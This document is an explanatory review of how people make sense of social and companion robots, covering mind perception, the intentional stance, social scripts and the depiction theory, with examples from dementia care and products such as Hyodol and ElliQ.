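# How People Make Sense of Social Robots as They Grow More Complex, in Mental Health Support and Companionship

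## Social robots and the question of what users take them to be

A social robot is a physical machine built to interact with people through speech, gesture, gaze, touch or other social signals. Examples include Pepper, a humanoid that shops and care homes have tried out; Paro, a furry baby seal for nursing-home residents to stroke; and ElliQ, a lamp-like tabletop device that talks to older people. In the last few years, developers have connected many such machines to large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can generate open-ended conversation. An owner can now talk with a robot for half an hour about her family, and she has to decide in some way what she is talking to. Researchers disagree about how people decide this and how much the answer matters when someone turns to a robot for company or mental health support.

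### What counts as a social robot

No definition of a social robot is accepted across the whole field. *What Makes a Robot Social?* (Henschel, Laban and Cross, 2021) draws on an analysis by Sarrica and colleagues of the definitions published in one robotics journal between 2009 and 2015. Most described a robot with a physical body and at least partial autonomy that interacts with people by communicating, cooperating and making decisions. The definitions also depended on the observer, since behaviour counts as social when people interpret it that way under current norms. An older definition by Fong and colleagues, used in *User Needs and Preferences for Multimodal Interaction in Social Robots*, has further requirements, including mutual recognition and learning from past experience.

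Users judge social robots by their own standard. Henschel and colleagues describe a long-term home study by de Graaf, Allouch and van Dijk in which people stressed two-way interaction above all other traits. They wanted a robot that could respond to them socially, show thoughts and feelings, and be there for them. They kept comparing the robot with their friends and found it lacking.

A chatbot is software that converses through text or voice and has no body. A voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa comes in a casing, but the casing plays no social role. Henschel and colleagues observe that Alexa and Google Assistant are neither modeled on the human form nor designed to form a relationship with the user. *Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (2026) reports an experiment that used a Pepper robot and an Amazon Echo Dot for the same two jobs, directing students to information and acting as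 a sounding board, with a laptop as a control. Each student tried all six combinations of device and job in about an hour, so the researchers could compare a robot with a body to a voice alone on the same task.

Some researchers reject the requirement that a social robot have a body. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points to people who describe disembodied agents as friends, tell them more over the months and grieve when a company withdraws them. On this account, a robot's advantage comes from its physical presence, and can disappear. In one experiment, a physical body made an agent seem more socially present when people could touch it, but had no effect or a negative one when they could not. Other results favour physical robots more clearly. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) cites a review of 65 studies by Deng and colleagues,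 in which people generally perceived physical agents more favourably than virtual ones, and an experiment by Leyzberg and colleagues, in which students learned more from a robot tutor in the room than from a voice or an on-screen character. The protocol *Health Care Social Robots in the Age of Generative AI* gives a practical reason to exclude chatbots: much of the burden in care is physical work. Because the evidence is mixed, findings about chatbots may not hold for physical robots and need to be labelled as chatbot findings.

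### Four lines of complexity

"More complex" can mean at least four things in a robot, and a machine may be far along one line and nowhere on another.

Open-ended language is the most noticeable change. Designers of earlier robots scripted dialogue trees, in which each expected remark led to a prepared reply. Dereshev and colleagues, whose work Henschel and colleagues describe, interviewed people who had lived or worked with Pepper for between eight months and more than three years. These users had expected conversation and were disappointed that exchanges were limited to one question and one answer, as with a smart speaker. An LLM composes each reply from the conversation so far, so the user can change the subject or return to something they said earlier.

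A robot can talk fluently without remembering its user from one session to the next. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of LLM-driven robots, describes systems that store a user's favourite topics and draw on past sessions to adjust how they coach or how fast they speak.

Autonomous action covers both who controls the robot and who starts an interaction. Wang and colleagues sort robots into those that a person operates remotely, those that share control with a person, and those that run without direct human control. In many studies, a hidden operator still supplies some of the robot's behaviour (the Wizard of Oz method), so readers have to ask whether participants were judging the machine or, unknowingly, its operator. A robot with some initiative may start a conversation or offer help without being asked.

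A robot may also use its body to communicate, by nodding while it listens, matching its face to the mood of a sentence, or looking away briefly to signal that it has not finished its turn. Timing is the hard part, since a smile two seconds late is worse than none. Wang and colleagues report that engineers often reduce the delay by having an LLM plan the behaviour and fixed rules carry it out.

Two robots now in people's homes show that physical and conversational abilities don't always advance together. Robbie, a wheeled Stretch 4 robot, works in the home of a New Hampshire couple and was described by an AP reporter in ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026). Several times a day, it rolls out of the hallway on its own and leads the husband, who has dementia, through his exercises, but it speaks in simple prompts such as "Do you want to exercise now? Please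 answer yes or no." Hyodol, a South Korean doll for older people, is nearly the opposite. It can converse through ChatGPT, but its body is a cushioned toy with pigtails. Robots that combine both kinds of ability remain rare. *From Social Reasoning to Embodied Interaction* (2026) presents a system that combines long-term memory, unprompted engagement, facial expression and gesture on the humanoid robot Sophia, and describes such a unified physical agent as largely unexplored.

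### From written scripts to generated speech

Jibo, one of the first social robots for private buyers, illustrates the difficulties that scripted robots faced. Its makers introduced it in 2014 as a family robot that would form relationships with household members. The company was laying off staff by 2017 and sold its assets in 2018. In 2019, Jibo robots announced to their owners that the servers they relied on would soon shut down. Henschel and colleagues see the episode as a lesson about expectations that a robot could not meet.

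Researchers began studying LLM-driven robots soon afterwards. Wang and colleagues searched the literature in July 2025 and, from 904 records, kept 86 studies in which people interacted with a real or simulated LLM-driven robot. Most dated from 2024 and 2025. In one of these studies, Hsu and colleagues worked with people living with dementia for three years, during which they replaced their robot's hidden human operator with a GPT model.

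When an LLM replaces a script, designers no longer know in advance everything a robot will say. They set a character and some limits, but the robot may still say something false or unsuitable, so some teams have a person approve its replies. Users can also no longer explain a remark by assuming that somebody wrote it.

Products on sale tend to mix scripted lines with text generated by a language model. The Hyodol doll combines ChatGPT with scripts that the head of the company, Kim Ji-hee, based on interviews with older people, as AFP reported in Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). When the owner comes home, the doll says, "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day." The line suggests longing and patience, but Kim wrote it in advance. A robot's speech can therefore invite its owner to see a mind in it even without advanced technology.

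### Companion robots in late 2026

The main market for companion robots is older people who live alone. Hyodol's maker says that about 14,500 of the dolls are in use in South Korea, some privately owned and others in nursing homes or on loan from local governments. Two other Korean firms, Wonderful Platform and Mr Mind, supply similar devices. In the United States, older adults use ElliQ in thousands of homes, according to a notice from the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026), which is recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with one for about eight weeks. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) reports that some US states subsidise companion robots through public health programmes. Care homes also use cheap robot cats and dogs that purr, bark and respond to touch but do not hold conversations.

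These numbers are small compared with those for chatbots, and most of the robots are simple and stationary. The AP reporter who visited Robbie found that humanoid robots are still far from useful in most homes, and dangerous to frail people if the robots fall.

### Terms for what users do

*Are friends electric?* distinguishes a robot's ontological status, as a manufactured machine, from its psychological status, which is what the robot is to the person using it. Most of the vocabulary in this field concerns psychological status.

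Sense-making is the process by which a person works out what a robot is, what it is doing and how to treat it. Persson, Thunman and colleagues (2024) observed this process in five Swedish care homes in *Robotic misinformation in dementia care*. In one scene, a care worker shows a resident a robot cat without explaining it. The resident stares, asks "Is it alive?" and begins to stroke it. Persson and colleagues use the philosopher George Herbert Mead's idea that people start making sense of something when it resists their habits, such as an object that purrs like a cat but doesn't quite seem to be one.

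Mental-state attribution is narrower, and means describing or explaining a robot's behaviour by beliefs, wishes, intentions or feelings, as in "it wants me to stay". Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, reviewed 155 studies and found that people attribute mental states more readily to robots than to computers, and most readily to other people. They also found that people's self-reports can conflict with their non-verbal behaviour or brain activity, so whether users appear to attribute minds to robots depends partly on how a study measures it.

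Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. Psychologists distinguish it from animism, which means only treating a lifeless thing as alive. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* gives the example of a person who feels that a doll shut in a box must be lonely, which goes beyond animism because loneliness requires a mind.

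Mind perception is seeing something as having mental capacities, and the standard account of it comes from an online survey. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 completed questionnaires about thirteen characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and an early social robot named Kismet. Respondents compared the characters two at a time, judging, for example, whether a girl of five is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee. The questions covered eighteen capacities, which the researchers sorted into two groups by finding which ones rose and fell together across the characters. They called the first group experience, the capacity to feel, and its eleven items included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. The second was agency, the capacity to think, plan, communicate and act, and its seven items included self-control and memory.

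The distinction has moral consequences. Respondents thought that characters higher in agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience), and that characters higher in experience would be more painful to harm (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* restates the finding that people usually attribute some agency to machines but almost no experience. Recognising emotion fell under agency, so an owner can believe that her robot notices she is sad and still doubt that it feels anything about it.

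Experience and agency may not be separate dimensions. In the original data, experience accounted for 88% of the variation and agency for 8%, and *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* argues for a single dimension. The distinction is still useful for robots because people seem inclined to attribute thinking and feeling to them separately.

### Why interpretation carries high stakes

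Companion robots go disproportionately to people who could be harmed by misunderstanding what the robots are. Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old owner of a Hyodol companion doll whom AFP interviewed, lives alone, has little contact with her daughter and fell into severe depression after back surgery. She prefers her Hyodol to people, because people have hurt her and the doll never does. If someone in her position believes that the doll waits for her all day, she may hesitate to go out. A distressed user who takes a robot for a private confidant may also misjudge who else will learn of her troubles, because Hyodol can pass recordings about mood, sleep and pain to welfare workers, with the user's prior consent.

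What users take a robot to be matters even more when they have cognitive impairment. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia* reviews studies in which nursing-home staff reported that some residents took robot pets for live animals. Some refused the robot because they did not want a cat to look after. One man asked for a cage and a collar and grew frustrated because he mistakenly believed he had to care for it. Researchers also worried about how owners who were attached to their robot would react if it broke down.

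The concern about people with psychosis is mostly inferred from studies that did not involve robots. Hajdúk, Pavelková and colleagues (2018), in *Attribution of Intentions in Patients with Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders with Persecutory Delusions*, note earlier suggestions that such patients can see intentions where there are none. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize* describes two forms of this over-sensitivity: a common paranoid form, and a rarer one in which the person believes that someone else is in love with them. A robot that watches, remembers and says "I love you" could encourage either. But the link to illness is not simple. *Two Sides of Theory of Mind* found that the extent to which people with paranoid schizophrenia attributed mental states to moving shapes did not depend on the severity of their positive symptoms, such as delusions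 and hallucinations.

### A robot that falls silent

In an invented case, a woman who lives alone is telling her companion robot about a quarrel with her son. The robot has been answering for ten minutes and has asked about the son by name. Then it stops replying, though its lights are still on.

A user may think her robot is upset, perhaps at something she said, or think it is broken and check the plug. She may play along with it much as she would with a child's toy, or call her niece to ask what is wrong with it. She could do all four within five minutes. Hannibal (2016), in *Sense-making processes of human-robot encounters*, expected people to shift constantly between experiencing robots as tools and as social beings.

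Researchers have three main views of what she is doing. In the first, she attributes a mind to the robot, and "it's upset" is the same kind of explanation she would give for a friend's silence. In the second, she responds socially without believing the robot has a mind. She may be following a social script, a learned routine such as returning a greeting, which people can follow without thinking. Or she may be treating the robot as a depiction of a character, as a puppet is. In the third, she works out what the robot is by using it and talking about it with other people, so her call to her niece is as much a part of the process as what she says to the robot.

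The views differ on whether a woman who calls her robot upset has an ontological commitment, meaning that she believes the robot really is upset. They also differ in their reasons for expecting or doubting that a more capable robot will seem to have more of a mind. Finally, they differ on how much a robot's value as company or as support in distress depends on what its user takes it to be.

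## First view: people attribute minds to robots

On the first view, people explain robots with the concepts they use for each other because they have no concepts for robots that are as good. A woman whose robot goes silent, for example, explains its silence as she would a friend's.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do, and *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* (Schellen and Wykowska, 2019) applies them to robots. From the physical stance, a person uses laws of cause and effect, as when she expects a ball rolling towards the edge of a table to fall. From the design stance, she relies on what the makers built the thing to do. A driver expects her car to slow when she presses the brake, even if she doesn't know how the brakes work. From the intentional stance, she treats the thing as a rational agent. She works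 out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then she expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Someone taking the intentional stance can ignore nearly everything about how a thing works, which makes the stance useful when the workings are too complicated to follow. Dennett's usual example was a chess computer. An opponent who assumes that the machine "wants" to win and "knows" the rules can narrow its next move to a few good ones. Nobody can predict the move by tracing currents through the circuits, and reading the program would take far longer than the game.

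The owner of a robot that talks through an LLM is in much the same position, since the robot has no script she could consult. She can still predict that if the robot "knows" her son visited on Sunday and "wants" to cheer her up, it will ask about the visit. Her prediction can succeed even though, as Schellen and Wykowska point out, social robots have no beliefs or desires in the everyday sense and developers may only program them to act as if they did. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, notes that in Dennett's framework, taking the stance doesn't commit a person to thinking that the robot's wishes are real.

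Someone taking the intentional stance predicts behavior by working out what an agent ought to do, so the stance works only while the system behaves sensibly. If a chip fails in the chess computer, thinking about what the computer wants won't help its opponent predict its moves, and the opponent has to go back to the design or physical stance.

### Three reasons to start from the human case

Dennett's argument shows why mental explanations can be useful, but not why people also give them for simple machines they could understand in other ways. In 2007, the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory of anthropomorphism that explains this.

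The first factor is the knowledge that comes to mind. Everyone knows in detail what being human is like, but most people know very little about robots. When people meet an unfamiliar agent, they base their first guess on what they know about humans, then correct it if they know something better. A robotics engineer can correct a great deal, while someone who has never owned a computer may not know enough to correct anything.

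The second factor is the wish to predict and control one's surroundings, which psychologists call effectance. It should be stronger when a robot behaves unpredictably or when much depends on what it does next. The third is the need for social contact. People who lack human company have more reason to find company in an object, so the theory predicts that lonely people will attribute more of a mind to the same robot than other people will. An older person who lives alone, knows little about machines and depends on her robot for medicine reminders would be high on all three factors.

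This theory covers more than the intentional stance does. A person who feels that a robot has a kind face is anthropomorphising it, but she is not yet predicting anything. *Anthropomorphism of Robots* (Crowell, Deska and colleagues, 2019) points out that the theory implies the causes of anthropomorphism can lie in the person or in the object, which makes it useful for sorting evidence. A robot's looks and behaviour can bring to mind what its user knows about people. How far she relies on that knowledge depends on what else she knows, how much she needs to predict the robot and how lonely she is.

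### Explaining people and robots alike

If people use the same concepts for robots and humans, their explanations of both should have the same structure. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf summarise the psychologist Bertram Malle's account of that structure. People explain intentional actions by reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that led the agent to act, and unintentional events by mere causes. "She left early because she wanted to catch the train" gives a reason, and "she slipped because the floor was wet" gives a cause. A reason need not contain a mental verb. "She left early because the last train goes at ten" makes sense only if she knew about the train. Researchers can therefore find mental-state attributions in explanations that don't mention mental states.

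De Graaf and Malle applied this method to robots. They first had people rate short descriptions of behaviour for how intentional, desirable and surprising it was. Their materials included a story about a robot nurse looking after an ill boy in hospital. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), which reuses the materials, explains that each participant judged only humans or only robots, so nobody could compare the two and adjust their answers. People rated some behaviours similarly for humans and robots, but not all. De Graaf and Malle published the behaviours that people rated differently as a separate set.

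In a 2019 study, they examined how people explain robot behaviour. According to Thellman and de Graaf, this work and a related experiment suggest that people spontaneously explain robot behaviour with the same tools they use for human behaviour. In the related experiment, *The Intentional Stance toward Robots*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) asked 90 people about eight behaviours performed by a person or a humanoid robot. Schellen and Wykowska report that in both lines of research, ratings of how intentionally the robot had acted were close to those for a human. They caution that participants read scenarios or looked at pictures, and so gave considered opinions about robots rather than reacting to one in the room.

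People also expect robots to explain themselves in mental terms. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) sorts such explanations by whether they refer to beliefs, desires, perceptions or emotions, among other things. One respondent wrote that a robot "was fed up of being inside". Another said that a robot that looked little like a human had hung up the washing to save money instead of using the dryer.

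Some people go further and attribute beliefs about other minds. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which a man distracts a Pepper robot and, while it looks away, moves a ball from under one cup to another. Nineteen per cent explained the robot's next action by saying it believed the man was deceiving it, although such robots arguably cannot form beliefs of this kind. Those participants were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later negotiation, which suggests that the attribution was more than a way of talking. The evidence is thin, however, and Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024) note in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* that researchers have paid little attention to such attributions.

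### What the robot contributes

The broadest evidence on what leads people to attribute minds to robots comes from a review of 155 studies by Thellman and colleagues. It found that attribution depended on the person as well as on the robot's behaviour, appearance and identity. People attributed more mind to robots than to computers and less than to humans, and the size of these differences seemed to depend on whether the robots behaved in a socially interactive way.

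*Beyond human-likeness* (Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2024) used brain imaging to compare the effects of appearance and social behaviour. The researchers scanned 42 young men while they played rock-paper-scissors against four opponents: a woman, a humanoid robot, a "mechanoid" robot with a forklift and expressive pixel eyes, and a computer. Each player watched a video of his opponent before and after each series of games. During play, he saw the same scorecard for every opponent, and the researchers fixed the wins and losses. Any difference in brain activity during play therefore had to come from what he knew or remembered about the opponent.

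The researchers had predicted that brain regions involved in thinking about other minds would respond more strongly the more human the opponent looked, and several of those regions did. But the players had found the mechanoid more fun and more competitive than the humanoid, perhaps because it behaved like a bad loser. When it lost, it pouted, slammed its forklift on the table and drove round in circles, while the humanoid lowered its arms and shook its head. When the researchers ranked the opponents by "socialness" instead, placing the mechanoid above the humanoid, the trend fitted the data somewhat better.

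This result is suggestive at most. Jastrzab and colleagues chose the second ordering after seeing the ratings, and they call the analysis exploratory. During play, activity in these regions did not differ significantly between the two robots, or between either robot and the computer. Both orderings put the woman at the top and the computer at the bottom, so a strong response to the woman would make either one appear to fit the data. The researchers had also told the players that the robots would play strategically and the computer would choose at random, which by itself gives a player less reason to think about what the computer is planning.

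A robot's behaviour can affect how people see its mind even when its body stays the same. In *Mind Perception in HRI*, Cucciniello, Sangiovanni and colleagues (2023) showed 146 people videos of a Pepper giving a man a cognitive test in a friendly, a neutral or an authoritarian style. The friendly Pepper encouraged him and used informal language, while the authoritarian one stared at him with red eyes and told him that time was running out. Each participant saw two styles and chose which robot better fitted each of the eighteen capacities from Gray and colleagues' survey. People thought the friendly robot more capable of joy and pleasure, and the authoritarian one more capable of fear, pain and rage. Of the 43 who compared the authoritarian robot with the neutral one, 33 thought it the more conscious. But participants had to pick one robot each time, even if they believed that neither was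 conscious. The study therefore shows that style changes which mental states seem to fit a robot, but it can't show whether style changes how much of a mind people think the robot has.

Much simpler cues can also affect how people judge a robot's mind. In one experiment in *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, a robot took either the shorter or the longer route to a goal. People rated the robot as more able to learn and more sensitive to its surroundings when it took the shorter route, though they had only seen it move across a floor. This is what we would expect if people look for rational action and infer a mind when they find it.

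### What the user contributes

People differ in how much of a mind they attribute to the same robot. The review by Thellman and colleagues names the user's age and motivation as influences. Cucciniello and colleagues describe a study in which older people attributed more of a mind to a humanoid robot than young adults did. They also describe a study by Stafford and colleagues in a retirement village, where residents who chose to use a robot over two weeks knew more about computers and attributed less agency to robots than residents who did not. This fits the idea that knowledge of machines helps people correct their initial assumption that a robot is like a person. It also shows that people can want to use a robot without seeing much of a mind in it.

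Some of the variation in how people explain a robot's behaviour exists before they meet it. Jastrzab and colleagues cite a finding that electrical activity in people's resting brains can predict whether they will favour mental or mechanical explanations. What people have heard about the robot matters too. Schellen and Wykowska describe an experiment by Özdem and colleagues in which the robot avatar stayed the same, but brain regions for thinking about minds were more active when participants believed that a person was controlling it.

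A user's attention also varies from minute to minute. In *Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022) tested whether mental explanations take less effort than mechanical ones. They used picture stories about iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, each with a mechanical and a mental description. For example, one mechanical description was that iCub tracked a girl's hand movements, and the mental alternative was that it understood that she wanted the ball.

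In the first of four online experiments, 79 people saw one description and then the other, and decided whether to switch. Those who switched from the mechanical description to the mental one did so about 370 milliseconds faster than those who switched the other way. In the other three experiments, with 72 people each, participants also had to remember a simple or a complicated pattern of black and white squares. In the second and fourth experiments, when participants memorized a complicated pattern before the story began, they chose mental descriptions faster than mechanical ones, by about 200 and 400 milliseconds respectively. With a simple pattern, there was no reliable difference. In the third experiment, the pattern appeared only after the story and had no effect. Spatola and colleagues conclude that mental effort matters early, while a person is forming a picture of what the robot is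 doing.

These are differences in response speed. Harder patterns did not change the proportion of mental descriptions people chose in the second and third experiments, and raised it only slightly in the fourth. A second analysis of the data from the fourth experiment did not confirm the effect on speed. Participants also could not respond until the descriptions had been on screen for three seconds, which is a long time for a reflex. The finding therefore supports only the modest claim that mental explanations of a robot may come to mind more easily, especially when people are busy, and that people can still reject them.

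### The silent robot on the first view

On this view, the woman whose robot stops answering is choosing between a reason, such as "it's upset about what I said", and a cause, such as "the battery has run down". Several things point her towards a reason. The robot has been replying sensibly for ten minutes and has used her son's name, so she already has an idea of what it knows and wants. Its lights are on, and when a person goes silent in the middle of a conversation about a family quarrel, the silence usually means something.

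Her own state also suggests that she will attribute a mind to the robot. She lives alone, is preoccupied with the quarrel, and probably cannot picture how the robot produces a reply. The silence is also unexpected, and Cucciniello and colleagues cite earlier work in which people perceived more intention in agents that were unpredictable or performed poorly. A failure can therefore make a robot seem more like it has a mind. *When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) distinguishes failures caused by a lack of ability from those caused by a lack of effort, but she cannot tell from the silence whether the robot is unable or unwilling to answer.

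If she is really using the intentional stance, her explanation should guide what she does. She might apologise, change the subject or give the robot a few minutes, as she would with a friend. If none of this works, the stance no longer helps her predict what the robot will do, and she has reason to fall back on the design stance and check the plug. The first view can therefore explain both the apology and checking the plug. Because it can explain such different behaviour, it needs to make predictions that could fail.

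### What the view predicts, and what would count against it

If people attribute minds to robots partly because they cannot follow the mechanism, they should do so more as robots become harder to understand. The increase should be largest among users who know least about the technology and among those who are distracted or lonely, and it should shrink as owners get used to their robots. Spatola and colleagues cite Lemaignan and colleagues' proposal that anthropomorphism is at first proportional to a robot's novelty and later stabilises.

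The two theories behind this view disagree about robots that are both hard to understand and unreliable. Suppose a robot talks sensibly for ten minutes and then forgets who it is talking to. On Dennett's account, the lapse makes mental explanations less useful, because the robot no longer acts as a rational agent would. On the three-factor theory, the same lapse makes the user want more to make sense of the robot, so she may see more of a mind in it. To tell the theories apart, researchers would have to vary how understandable a robot is separately from how reliable it is, which none of the experiments above did.

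It would count against the whole view if people who could see exactly how a robot worked gave as many mental explanations as people who could not, because difficulty understanding the mechanism would then not be the cause. A study of Hyodol doll owners might test this, since some of the doll's affectionate lines are prewritten and others come from a language model. It would also count against the view if people called a robot upset but did none of the things they would do for an upset person. They might then be following a social script rather than trying to explain the robot.

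The most direct challenge to this view is evidence that people prefer mechanical explanations when they have the choice. The iCub stories come from a questionnaire by Marchesi and colleagues, in which people judge, for example, whether the robot is looking at three coins because it thinks it deserves more or because it is counting. In the first study to use it, *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, the answers leaned somewhat towards mechanical explanations, though many favoured mental ones. Jastrzab and colleagues also cite research in which people interacted with robots live and most described them in mechanical terms.

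A defender of the first view can reply that people may think of a mental explanation first and only then settle on a mechanical one, and the response times from Spatola and colleagues are consistent with this. But this reply weakens the claim, because it means that the mental explanation comes easily to people but many of them then reject it, at least for the fairly simple robots in these studies. The participants had little reason to care why iCub was looking at the coins, and none of them was in the position of the woman with the silent robot, who does have a reason to care.

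## Second view: people respond socially without believing in a mind

People can describe a robot as a machine and still greet it, thank it and apologise to it. Two theories explain how they can do this without believing it has a mind. In one, they respond before thinking about what the robot is. In the other, they know it is a machine and play along with the character it presents.

### Social cues and scripts

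In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and Youngme Moon argued that people treat computers as social actors, automatically applying the social rules they use with each other. A social cue from the machine, such as a voice or a greeting, is enough to trigger a script, which the person follows without asking whether it makes sense with a machine. Nass and Moon called this mindlessness. Reeves and Nass called their version the media equation, "media = real life".

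*Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) describes an early experiment by Nass, Moon and Green. A computer taught people facts, speaking to half of them in a male voice and to the other half in a female voice. When the researchers later asked about the computer's knowledge, people who had heard the male voice said it knew more about technology than romance, and people who had heard the female voice said the opposite.

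A computer's voice doesn't indicate what it knows, so participants who stopped to think would have had no reason to connect the two. They seem to have applied a stereotype about men and women out of habit. They could do this without believing that the computer had a mind, although the result doesn't rule out that some believed it did, or that they were thinking of a person behind the voice.

In a commentary on Clark and Fischer's article, Förster, Broz and Neerincx describe a clearer case of habit overriding judgement. A man was teaching the names of shapes to Deechee, a childlike humanoid robot, and the researchers had asked him to talk to it as he would to a two-year-old. In his second session he switched to single words because he guessed that this would suit the robot's learning algorithm. He was still using single words in his fifth session when Deechee said "done" at the wrong moment.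 He answered, "No! Don't say done!" and soon afterwards was explaining to the robot who was supposed to say what. Förster and colleagues think that automatic habits of conversation briefly overrode his plan. He is only one participant, but he scolded the robot like a child after he had apparently decided to treat it as a machine.

People respond to the same cue in different ways, whereas nearly everyone should respond in much the same way if cues triggered scripts automatically. In one of Fischer's studies, the robot dog Aibo said "Yes, hello. How are you?" to people who were about to guide it along a route. One laughed and said she was good. Another waited two seconds and said, "Go straight." In a study by Lee, Kiesler and Forlizzi, about half the people who typed messages to a robot receptionist began with a greeting. The greeters were more polite, made more small talk and told the robot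 more about themselves. Fischer calls people who join in "players" and the rest "non-players".

The proportion of players also varies between studies. Clark and Fischer report that 97% of a group of 9- to 15-year-olds returned the greeting of the humanoid Robovie, 78% of people in a Danish concert hall returned the greeting of the service robot Smooth, and 40% of people in a laboratory greeted a robotic wheelchair. A defender of the social-actors account could say that a wheelchair gives weaker cues than a humanoid, and the groups also differed in age and setting. Differences in how people respond to the same robot are harder to explain by cues alone.

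### The machine, the prop and the character

People know that social robots are artifacts, yet interact with them as if they were people or pets. Clark and Fischer call this the social artifact puzzle. They propose that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a social agent, as they do a puppet or a statue.

They explain depiction with Michelangelo's *David*. The piece of Carrara marble in a Florence gallery is what they call the base scene. A viewer sees some of its features as the shape of a man and ignores others, such as surface damage. The marble seen this way is the depiction proper. The viewer uses it to imagine the scene depicted, in which the biblical David prepares to attack Goliath. The three correspond part by part. For example, a portion of the marble is also a carved hand, which stands for David's own.

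A robot has the same structure. The base of Asimo, a humanoid made by Honda, is a machine of metal, plastic and sensors. The depiction is that machine seen as a figure with a head, arms and legs, much as a child sees a doll. Clark and Fischer call this figure the prop. The character is a humanlike male who can walk, talk and kick footballs. People use the name "Asimo" for all three, so the differences are easy to miss. "Asimo was manufactured in Japan" is about the machine, "Asimo looks like an adult" is about the prop, and "Asimo likes to kick footballs" is about the character.

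People also have to judge which features of the machine belong to the character. Asimo has no mouth, but people accept that the character can speak. In one recorded scene described by Clark and Fischer, Smooth brought water to three Danish adults and said "Cheers!" to one of them. She lifted her glass and said "Cheers" back, although Smooth has no arms to raise a glass.

### Talking to a character while knowing about the machine

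People watching a film imagine themselves inside another world, where they can only look on. With a puppet or a robot, they imagine the character entering their own world, where they can talk to it. Clark and Fischer give the example of a 1964 television appearance by the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen. His dummy, Charlie McCarthy, asked Bergen's daughter Candice to go dancing, and she told Charlie it was a great idea, though she knew throughout that her father was working the dummy.

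Clark and Fischer describe such a scene as two layers of activity. In layer 1, a man turns a dummy's head and produces words. In layer 2, Charlie asks Candice to dance. Candice engages with layer 2, meaning she gets absorbed in it and answers as if Charlie had asked her. She also appreciates layer 1, meaning she understands what is producing the scene. A woman talking to a companion robot would do both too. In layer 1, a loudspeaker plays a question about her son. In layer 2, a character asks after him, and she answers the character. She can do this while knowing about the loudspeaker, just as a theatregoer can follow a play while knowing an actor's name.

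Pretending in this sense can still involve real objects and actions. When a man kicks a ball back and forth with Asimo, the ball and the kicking are real, even though the character is fictional.

The two layers also explain how people can change their attitude to a robot so quickly. Just after the toast, Beth tilted her head towards one of her friends and spoke in Danish, a language Smooth hadn't used. Clark and Fischer point out that this would be very impolite in front of a person. If Beth was playing along with a character, she could stop at any moment. But if she had returned the toast because she was following a script, it is unclear why the rules of politeness stopped applying a moment later.

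Clark and Fischer find the same double attitude in what people say about robots. Kahn and colleagues let 90 young people spend 15 minutes with the robot Robovie and then questioned them. Of these, 60% said Robovie had feelings, and 89% said a person could sell it. According to the depiction theory, they could give both answers because the first is about the character and the second is about the machine. Aibo owners on an online forum described their robot dog as a pal or one of the family, but three-quarters of the postings also contained words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer".

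These answers fit other theories too. Friedman and Tasimi note in their commentary that people buy and sell dogs without thinking of them as depictions of dogs. Someone who says that a robot has feelings and that its owner can sell it may think of the robot as a real agent with limited rights.

### Who answers for what the robot says

Clark and Fischer think that users hold the people behind a depiction responsible. They compare most social robots to employees. If a bakery server cheats a customer, the customer blames the server but holds the bakery, which they call the principal, legally responsible because the server acts on its authority. Similarly, a student whose robot tutor makes mistakes may blame the tutor but will hold the school or the robotics company responsible.

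In companionship, for example, the owner of a Hyodol doll could enjoy its scripted line about waiting for her all day as the doll's own remark, and still complain to the company if she found it manipulative. But to complain, she would have to know that somebody decided what the doll says. People can usually see a puppeteer or ventriloquist but not the people who control a robot, and Clark and Fischer accept that some users may have no idea who those people are. Caruana and Cross add in their commentary that young children, older people and people with intellectual disabilities may be especially likely to overestimate how far a robot acts by itself. The theory therefore fits some of the intended users of companion robots least well. For example, a nursing-home resident who thinks a robot cat is alive doesn't know that it is a depiction, so she isn't playing along with it.

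### Is anthropomorphism enough?

In a commentary on Clark and Fischer's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Petersen and Almor argue that ordinary anthropomorphism explains the same facts more simply than depiction does. A driver may beg or scold a car that won't start, although the car doesn't depict anybody, so they see no reason to explain talking to a robot differently. They also deny that switching between two attitudes is unique to depictions, because people do it with each other. An onlooker who sees a man fall and twitch looks for a physical cause, such as a seizure, and some customers treat service workers as machinery.

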